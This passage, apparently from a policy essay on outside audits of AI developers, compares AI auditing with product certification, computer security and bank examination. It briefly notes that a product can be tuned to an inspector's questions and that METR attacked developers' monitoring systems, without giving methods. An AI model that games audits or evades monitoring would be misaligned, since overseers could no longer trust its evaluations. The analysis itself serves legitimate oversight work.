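| Outsiders catch what auditors miss | Less well | Few people outside the company can observe its internal models |
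| Comparing many certified producers shows whether a scheme works | Less well | There are only a handful of developers |
| A detailed outside standard limits the auditor's discretion | Less well, for now | Developers write their own frameworks, and no set of audit criteria has general acceptance |

Certification of organic food, forestry and fair trade offers little guidance on auditing a product that its maker can tune to the inspector's questions, or on handling evidence that the inspector may not publish. Computer security and banking are more useful comparisons. Computer security firms routinely hire outsiders to attack their defences, and METR similarly attacked the developers' monitoring systems. On access to secrets, Anthropic compares its resident evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a government that can compel a bank to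 cooperate, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.
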